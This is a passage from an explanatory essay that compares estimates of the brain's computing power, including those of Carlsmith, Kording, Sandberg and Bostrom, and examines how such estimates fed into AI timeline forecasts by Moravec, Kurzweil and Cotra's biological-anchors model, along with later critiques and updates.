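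Several of the estimates also share inputs. The mechanistic estimate and the brain's TEPS both depend on the number of synapses and the average firing rate, and scaling up from the retina by synapses uses the synapse count too. Within the mechanistic method, the ranges for synapses, firing decisions and learning are not separate findings. They look similar because Carlsmith, as he explains, started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and then checked what a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover.

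Two people can also reach the same total from different inputs if the differences cancel. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, Kording multiplies 1e11 neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, counts one multiplication per spike at each synapse, and gets 1e15 per second. Carlsmith's middle values give almost the same total, with three times as many synapses, a firing rate about thirty times lower and ten times as many FLOPs per spike.

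The functional estimates are also biased, because they start from programs that people have already built and run, and researchers build programs that fit the hardware they can afford. If the visual cortex's job took 1e19 FLOP/s, no working program would exist to compare it with, and a researcher would probably scale up from a smaller program that did less.

Shared errors reduce the value of a second estimate. Suppose two estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 30 either way. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 11 if their errors are independent, but only to a factor of 25 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

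The most independent check on the mechanistic method is probably Moravec's estimate for the retina, which comes from robot vision and doesn't use spikes. Scaling it up to the whole brain by volume, using a realistic size for the retina, gives about 7e12, compared with 9e14 from Carlsmith's middle values. The two methods agree to within a factor of about 130.

### Where the large disagreements come from

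Carlsmith's estimate is 1e15, while Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons is 1e18. Most of the gap arises because Sandberg and Bostrom count time steps and Carlsmith counts spikes. Experiments could help settle which to count by showing whether anything unpredictable happens at a synapse between spikes.

The retina estimates differ because Moravec's is of the computation needed to find edges and motion, while the networks' are of the computation needed to reproduce the spikes of particular cells. These are different quantities, so no experiment will show which estimate is right. Moravec's approach is better for a computer that only has to do what people do. But in most of the brain, nobody can define a region's task well enough to program it, so researchers can only test a model by how well it copies the region's signals. Estimates therefore tend to be higher for the regions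 whose function is least understood.

The energy figures differ by a factor of more than three million, from 7e21 erased bits per second at the physical minimum energy to 2e15 transmissions per second at the energy a real synapse uses. Both can be consistent with the physics. The open question is whether the brain does much useful computing in steps that use less energy than a signal at a synapse, a possibility that only the higher figure allows for.

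### Trying the methods on a chip

Carlsmith tried the mechanistic method on a V100 chip because its computing power, unlike the brain's, is known. The chip has about 2e10 transistors, the switches that make up digital circuits, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high.

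The energy-limit method does even worse, giving a bound about a billion times the chip's FLOP/s. The functional method can give an estimate that is too low. If a V100 were playing Donkey Kong, an observer might conclude that it needed no more computing power than the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that can run the game with at most about half a million instructions per second.

The 6502, which ran at about 1e6 ticks per second, provides a second test. Michael Steil and collaborators simulated it transistor by transistor on a modern computer running at about 1e9 ticks per second, and the simulated chip ran at only about 1,000. The modern machine used about a million of its own ticks for each simulated tick. Carlsmith quotes a guess that the modern machine was actually two million times as fast as the 6502, which would put the overhead near two billion. Other ways of emulating the chip may be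 much more efficient.

These tests suggest that counting small parts can greatly overestimate what a system computes, but they don't provide a correction factor for the brain. The 6502 has around 3,500 transistors, so counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 3.5e9 operations per second. That is at least 7,000 times the number of instructions it can carry out per second, compared with a factor of 200,000 for the V100. Dividing 1e15 by 200,000 would give the brain 5e9 FLOP/s, about a fortieth of what DeepSeekMath-V2 uses to write at the speed of speech.

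The overcount also depends on the chips being digital. Carlsmith cites figures from Sarpeshkar showing that a digital circuit takes about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers. An analog circuit, which represents numbers by the strength of electric currents, takes 4 to 8, and it can add two currents by joining two wires. Allowing one FLOP per transistor would overcount the analog multiplication by at most a factor of eight and would not count the addition at all. Neurons add many of their inputs in much the same way. Rosa Cao, another expert Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that digital computers get their speed and reliability by ignoring most of what happens physically inside them. Cells did not evolve under that constraint, so physical details that are irrelevant in a chip may matter in a cell.

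Counting operations at too coarse a level gives too low an estimate. A V100 does most of its fastest arithmetic in 640 units called tensor cores. Counting one FLOP per core per tick gives 6.4e11 FLOP/s, which is more than 100 times too low because each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions at once. Counting one simple operation per neuron per millisecond would also give too low an estimate if the neuron's branches do a lot of work in parallel.

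Better measurements might not reveal the right level either. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 processor, in which they could record every transistor perfectly. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one video game but not two others. Those transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, rather than anything specific to that game. The researchers found real patterns in the data, but the patterns didn't explain how the processor works. Someone with complete recordings of a brain could still be unsure which events to count.

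### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith gives better than even odds that a computer with 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had the right software. He puts the chance that this would require more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He relies mainly on the mechanistic method, and he finds the arguments that its range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

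One reason to lower the estimate is that the brain may use many neurons to represent one number. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can be described by about ten variables. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain probably represents one variable with huge numbers of neurons because single neurons are too noisy, a problem that silicon doesn't have. Carlsmith would have investigated this first if he'd had more time. But modelling populations of neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed, since the population model in the 2008 roadmap still takes 1e15 FLOP/s.

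The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid. Its cells are slow and unreliable, the instructions for building it had to fit in a genome, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith gives less weight to the fact that some people manage without a cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, because the cerebellum has only about 10% of the brain's mass and tasks such as calligraphy may depend on it.

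On the other side, Carlsmith lists eight specific ways his range could be too low, including dendrites, time steps at synapses and unknown chemistry inside cells. He argues that these are correlated, since a brain that does very complicated processing at its synapses probably does it in its dendrites too. The chance that at least one is right is therefore lower than if they were independent, when a 10% chance for each would give 57%. Some of them also have counterparts that would lower the estimate. The true firing rate, for instance, could be below his range as well as above it.

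In an appendix, he gives probabilities for a narrower question, the minimum FLOP/s for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Each unit and connection has to play roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed | Probability | Running total | What could put the answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | 15% | Neurons fire less than 0.1 times a second, or one FLOP covers several spikes |
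| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | 45% | Simple neurons and synapses are enough, and learning adds little |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | 75% | Learning, dendrites or synaptic responses need up to 100 times more |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | 95% | Synapses need constant updating, or each neuron needs a large network |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | 100% | The energy arguments are wrong, or digital arithmetic is very bad at copying the brain's physics |

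The running total reaches only 45% at 1e15, which is consistent with his view that 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough, because the appendix requires a model with a unit for every neuron and a program that works differently might need less. The table also gives only a 60% chance that the answer lies between 1e13 and 1e17, so people who quote that range as nearly certain are more confident in it than he is. A 90% range, with 5% left at each end, would run from below 1e13 to 1e21. He warns that his probabilities were still shifting late in the project.

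Evidence since 2020 is a reason to shift some probability towards lower figures, though probably not much. The deep network that imitates a rat neuron gave an estimate of 2e21 for the whole brain, and was one of the few positive reasons to consider figures above 1e21. Spieler and colleagues' smaller network lowered that estimate to about 2e18, which removes much of the support for figures above 1e21 but is still between 1e17 and 1e21. The fly-brain model that got 91% of its tested predictions right with integrate-and-fire neurons also supports lower figures, at least for simple circuits.

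### Higher and lower judgements

Kording has no single estimate. For his low one, he notes that about half the brain's hardware handles vision, and that computers already do much of this with modest computing power. If the other half is no harder, today's hardware might be enough. His high estimate treats each neuron as a three-layer network that trains itself, which multiplies his 1e15 by 1e5 to give 1e20. He says the estimates span about ten orders of magnitude and that it's unclear where the brain lies in that range.

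His hunch about copying the firing of neurons is on the high side, though. He would divide each neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces, each about ten micrometres long. If 100 to 1,000 pieces each took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the brain would need 1.2e19 to 1.2e20 FLOP/s. He argues that if the brain can work out how to adjust a synapse to make a neuron fire more usefully, it can adjust the neuron's ion channels in the same way without extra resources, so it probably does both. The argument is plausible, but he acknowledges that current techniques are very bad at measuring changes in ion channels.

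Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, also expects an uncertainty of about ten powers of ten. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, he says that dendrites could conceivably add one to five powers of ten to a model that simply sums its inputs. He has heard no convincing argument that limits how much information a neuron can store, and storage in molecules such as DNA would change the estimates by several more powers of ten. But he also thinks that simplified models of dendrites may be good enough and that a piece of cortex may have far more computing capacity than its task requires, so his view supports a wide range of estimates more than a high one.

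Stephen Larson is the most sceptical. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he thinks that the evidence is too weak to support any conclusion, and that people should assume the most demanding case until someone shows that a simplification works. He suspects that neuroscientists emphasise spikes partly because they can measure them. He isn't persuaded by the energy limit either, since some of the brain's computing might not erase bits.

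Larson's rule is sensible for someone who is building a brain simulation and must not leave out anything that matters. It is a poor way to reach a best guess, because assuming the worst about every input produces a total that is probably far too high. The cautious choice also depends on the use, since a high figure is safer for a laboratory buying hardware but a low one is safer for someone who worries that existing hardware is already enough.

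Jacob Cannell's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's. He assumes 1e14 synapses, one spike per second and one low-precision operation per spike, which gives 1e14 operations per second. He thinks Carlsmith's report is solid overall but objects that its upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike relies mostly on one outlying expert. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepted Carlsmith's central figure for now. When pressed for his own guess, he said the brain's algorithms would need less than one FLOP per spike once programmers had adapted them to silicon, but nobody can check this until those algorithms are known.

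Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range. Sharma's 1e16 is the middle of the existing literature, so counting it as a new estimate would count the older ones twice. The 2025 neuromorphic paper and Ma and Guo's paper both give 6.24e18, which should be counted as one estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues state what they count, which makes their operation counts for mouse neurons more useful. Scaled to the human brain, their integrate-and-fire figures of about 3e14 to 2.6e16 FLOP/s fall inside Carlsmith's range.

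### Forming one's own range

1. Decide what the computer has to do. A program that only has to match human performance may need much less than one that has a unit for every neuron, and a faithful biological simulation may need much more.

2. Choose a middle value and a margin for each input. With 3e14 synapses and 0.3 spikes per second, each uncertain by a factor of 3, and 10 FLOPs per spike, uncertain by a factor of 10, the middle estimate is 9e14. Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones gives roughly 1e13 to 1e17, but the inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, their logarithms combine as √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.22. That is a factor of about 17, so the range is 5e13 to 1.5e16.

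3. Treat doubts about the method as separate cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that synapses need updating every millisecond, which would take 3e18 FLOP/s at 10 FLOPs per update, and a 20% chance that a coarser model could manage with less than 1e13. The median stays near 9e14, but a 90% range now has to reach past 3e18. These doubts widen the range far more than the uncertainty about synapse counts does.

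4. Use the other methods as checks and don't average them in. The ordinary average of 1e13, 1e15 and 1e21 is 3e20, which reflects almost nothing except the highest figure. A working program that does a large part of the brain's job with fewer FLOP/s is a good reason to lower the range. An estimate that reuses the same synapse count is hardly a reason to narrow it.

5. Give little probability to anything above 2e20, and less to anything above 7e21, unless there is a specific reason to think that the brain gets more than one FLOP's worth of work from a single ATP molecule or a single erased bit.

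## Using the estimate in AI forecasts

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a computer that matched the brain's FLOP/s would become cheap, and expected human-level AI at about that time. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain's FLOP/s to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI.

### Waiting for cheap hardware

Moravec first estimated the brain's speed in the early 1970s, at about 1e12 operations per second. The computers AI researchers used at the time were about a million times slower. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought those machines were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec instead wrote in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million single-chip computers in about ten years.

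By 1988 Hans Moravec had raised his estimate to 1e13 operations per second, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate again, to 1e14. Computing costs had begun to fall faster, so he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec thought AI would follow because a lack of hardware seemed to have held it back. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second, because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When their computers began to improve around 1990, their robots and speech recognisers did too.

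Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's speed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) recounts that Kurzweil calculated that matching the brain would take 2e16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2023.

Current prices allow a rough check. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, each processor die in Nvidia's GB200 system does 5e15 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision. A chip has two dies, so it does 1e16 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and about half that, 5e15, at the 8-bit precision Carlsmith has in mind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, and the table assumes $40,000. The table's last column also includes buildings, power and networking, based on Epoch AI's figures for a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. The data centre cost $35 billion and has the computing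 power of 700,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which do about 2e15 FLOP/s each.

| FLOP/s | Chips needed | Cost of the chips alone | Share of a data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (Moravec) | 1/50 | $800 | $2,500 |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith) | 1/5 | $8,000 | $25,000 |
| 2e16 (Kurzweil) | 4 | $160,000 | $500,000 |
| 1e17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 20 | $800,000 | $2.5 million |

Moravec's hardware forecast was remarkably good for one made almost three decades ahead, although the comparison uses the price of a fiftieth of a chip, which can't be bought separately. Kurzweil's was too optimistic. Three years after his forecast date, the hardware costs 160 to 500 times the price he predicted.

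Hardware alone did not produce human-level AI. Several supercomputers had passed 1e13 operations per second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but nobody had a program that could do a brain's work on them. Frontier, at 1.4e18 FLOP/s, now exceeds Carlsmith's whole range, and the New Carlisle data centre could supply 1e15 FLOP/s to each of 1.4 million simulated brains. Yet the language models that now do many human tasks can run on less than 1e14 FLOP/s.

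Moravec foresaw that learning would replace hand-written rules in AI programs, and that big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in robots, would do the training and then copy the results to the robots. He was wrong that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person, but a company that trains a model once can sell its use to millions of people. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

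### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's calculation includes training, which the hardware forecasts left out. She shared it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution.

As Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report, her main method starts by assuming that such a model needs about as many FLOP/s as a brain to work at human speed. Today's networks have a typical ratio of parameters to FLOPs, which gives the model's size, and larger networks need more training examples. The total is then:

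training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra calls the middle quantity the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The horizon might be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 1e9 seconds and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

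She made three other estimates. One is the computation a brain does while growing up, and another is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. The third assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but that each training example takes years.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
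| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, 1,000 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Genome-sized network | 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

These amounts are based on the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, levelling off once it was a million times lower. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She estimated an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median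 date to 2050.

### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor depends most directly on the brain estimate. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

Multiplying Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s by 1e9 seconds gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Cotra's figure is much higher, which Epoch AI puts at about 1e27 FLOP before her final adjustments and 1e28 after them. Getting 1e27 FLOP from 1e9 seconds requires either a brain that does 1e18 FLOP/s or an allowance for machines learning a thousand times less efficiently than people. The second is more likely, because Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work for the brain's speed.

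Developers passed 1e24 years ago.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 21 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |
| Probably Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3e27 | 1,300 |

The GPT-4 and Grok-3 figures come from Epoch AI's list of large models, and Grok 4's training run is the largest Epoch AI has documented. The last row is Nesov's unofficial estimate. Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, which is the lifetime compute of a brain at the top of Carlsmith's range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above that level by 2030.

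Models trained with this much computation can prove famous theorems, but they still fall short of a competent employee at much ordinary office work. One reason is that they learn very differently from people. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8e25 FLOP, must have processed about 1.6e13 tokens, or 1.2e13 words. A person who read three or four words a second for 32 years without sleeping would read about 3.5e9 words. The model therefore read over 3,000 times as many words, but did only about a ninetieth as much computation on each as a brain would at 1e15 FLOP/s. Nobody knows how to train a model to learn as much as a person does from so few words, even by using more computation on each.

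Evolution also shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and the lifetime calculation leaves out the computation this took. It is unclear how much this omission matters. Moravec pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections among 1e11 neurons, so most of the adult brain's detail must come from learning. But a few billion bits is more than enough to encode a very good learning method.

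Steven Byrnes defended the lifetime comparison in a 2021 essay about brain-inspired AI. He thinks researchers may eventually work out the brain's main learning algorithms and write programs that use them. Such a program would learn roughly as efficiently as a person, so it would need about a lifetime's computation, far less than the amounts Cotra considered more likely. A thousandfold allowance for inefficient learning would then be mostly unnecessary.

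If he is right, training could be cheap. At a third of its top speed, a $40,000 chip would take 19 years to do 1e24 FLOP, so 100 chips would take about ten weeks. With each chip's price spread over four years, the cost would be around $200,000, plus electricity. Even 1e26 FLOP would cost only about $20 million. But hardware would then no longer be the limiting factor, and the calculation can't be used to predict when anyone will discover the algorithms.

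### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objects to any forecast that starts from the brain. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be read off a graph. More knowledge lowers the amount of computation needed, so a forecaster could know the brain's FLOP/s exactly and still not know how much computation the first successful design will need.

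Yudkowsky compares this to forecasting AI from the brain's power use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. That forecast is plainly absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting from computation looks reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. He also notes that if matching an animal's computing power were enough, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

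The analogy goes too far, because training a network with more computation reliably improves it, while giving a computer more electricity does nothing by itself. But it shows why two systems with the same total FLOPs can still differ in ability, as in the Llama example.

Cotra partly anticipates the objection. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, so if it would work by 2050, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper way by then. On this reading, her date is a soft upper limit. She expected her model to overestimate probabilities for the near future, when data or regulation might cause delays, and to underestimate them for the distant future, when researchers would have had time to find other methods.

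Yudkowsky replied that the brute-force method can give an upper limit only if it works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. That has been wrong so far, and the results of scaling have supported Cotra's view.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had explained the method for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, also defended Moravec. He thought a 1988 forecast of human-level AI for 2010 to 2020 looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that no such AI was near. This is a fair defence of Moravec's rough timing but weak evidence for the brain comparison, since a lucky guess could have been as accurate.

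### What a factor of 100 does to the date

If the brain does 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the computation required for AI is 100 times higher in forecasts based on hardware prices or a lifetime's computation. The increase is larger in forecasts based on training a brain-sized network, because a bigger network also needs more training examples. Nesov assumes that the best number of parameters grows with the square root of the training computation, so 100 times more parameters would take 10,000 times more computation.

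The delay is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If computation grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold increase takes log 100 ÷ log 5, or 2.9 years.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay from a factor of 100 | Delay from a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, as Cotra assumed | 1.3 times | 17 years | 33 years |
| Computing power of new AI chips since 2024 | 2.5 times | 5 years | 10 years |
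| Effective computation, as Cotra expected | 3.6 times | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Training computation of leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Effective computation, as measured later | 10.7 times | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra FLOPs. The figure for new chips comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The brain estimate strongly affected Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, which depended on prices alone, but it matters much less when spending is also growing quickly and algorithms are improving quickly. It would matter more again if growth slowed. Nesov projects training runs of 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031, which is growth of only 2.2 times a year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 100 takes almost six years.

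Lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 100 reduces the lifetime figure to 1e22 FLOP, which GPT-3's training had already exceeded in 2020. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't treat a lifetime's computation as the point at which human-level AI arrives.

Cotra's growth rate for effective computation turned out to matter more than her brain estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumptions with what happened. She was close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became 3 times as efficient. Effective computation would take 22 years to grow a trillion-fold at her overall rate of 3.6 times a year, and 12 years at the later figure of 10.7 times a year. That ten-year difference is larger than the delay that raising the computation requirement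 10,000-fold would cause at either rate.

Cotra's rate of progress in algorithms came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which showed that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought progress on a transformative model would be harder. Even the original rate, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

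Alexander also found that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her dates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. With the measured growth rates, an updated version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 puts human-level AI in 2030 rather than the original 2043.

Better algorithms also change where current models fall relative to the anchors. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, it rose about 730-fold, and the 1.3e27 FLOP in Nesov's estimate is equivalent to roughly 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 100 times Cotra's lifetime median and 1% of the median for her shortest-horizon network.

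### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts mostly keep Cotra's framework but no longer base the required computation on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, still asks when effective computation will reach a required level. But its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that level from the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up research, and how much revenue it earns. Forecasters can check these measures every few months, unlike the number of FLOPs needed to match a synapse.

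AI Futures Project mainly forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The change has not ended the argument about Cotra's method. The debate in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (February 2026) includes the view that her error doesn't undermine the method, and that the original anchors have some value if people use them privately and know their limits. An early reader of Cotra's draft praised it for letting people use their own estimate of the computation required and keep the rest of the model. The AI Futures Project does much the same, and so far the framework has been more useful than its biological estimates.

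In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She now works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. She measures progress by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can complete. In January 2026 she used this measure to forecast the year's progress in software engineering. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.
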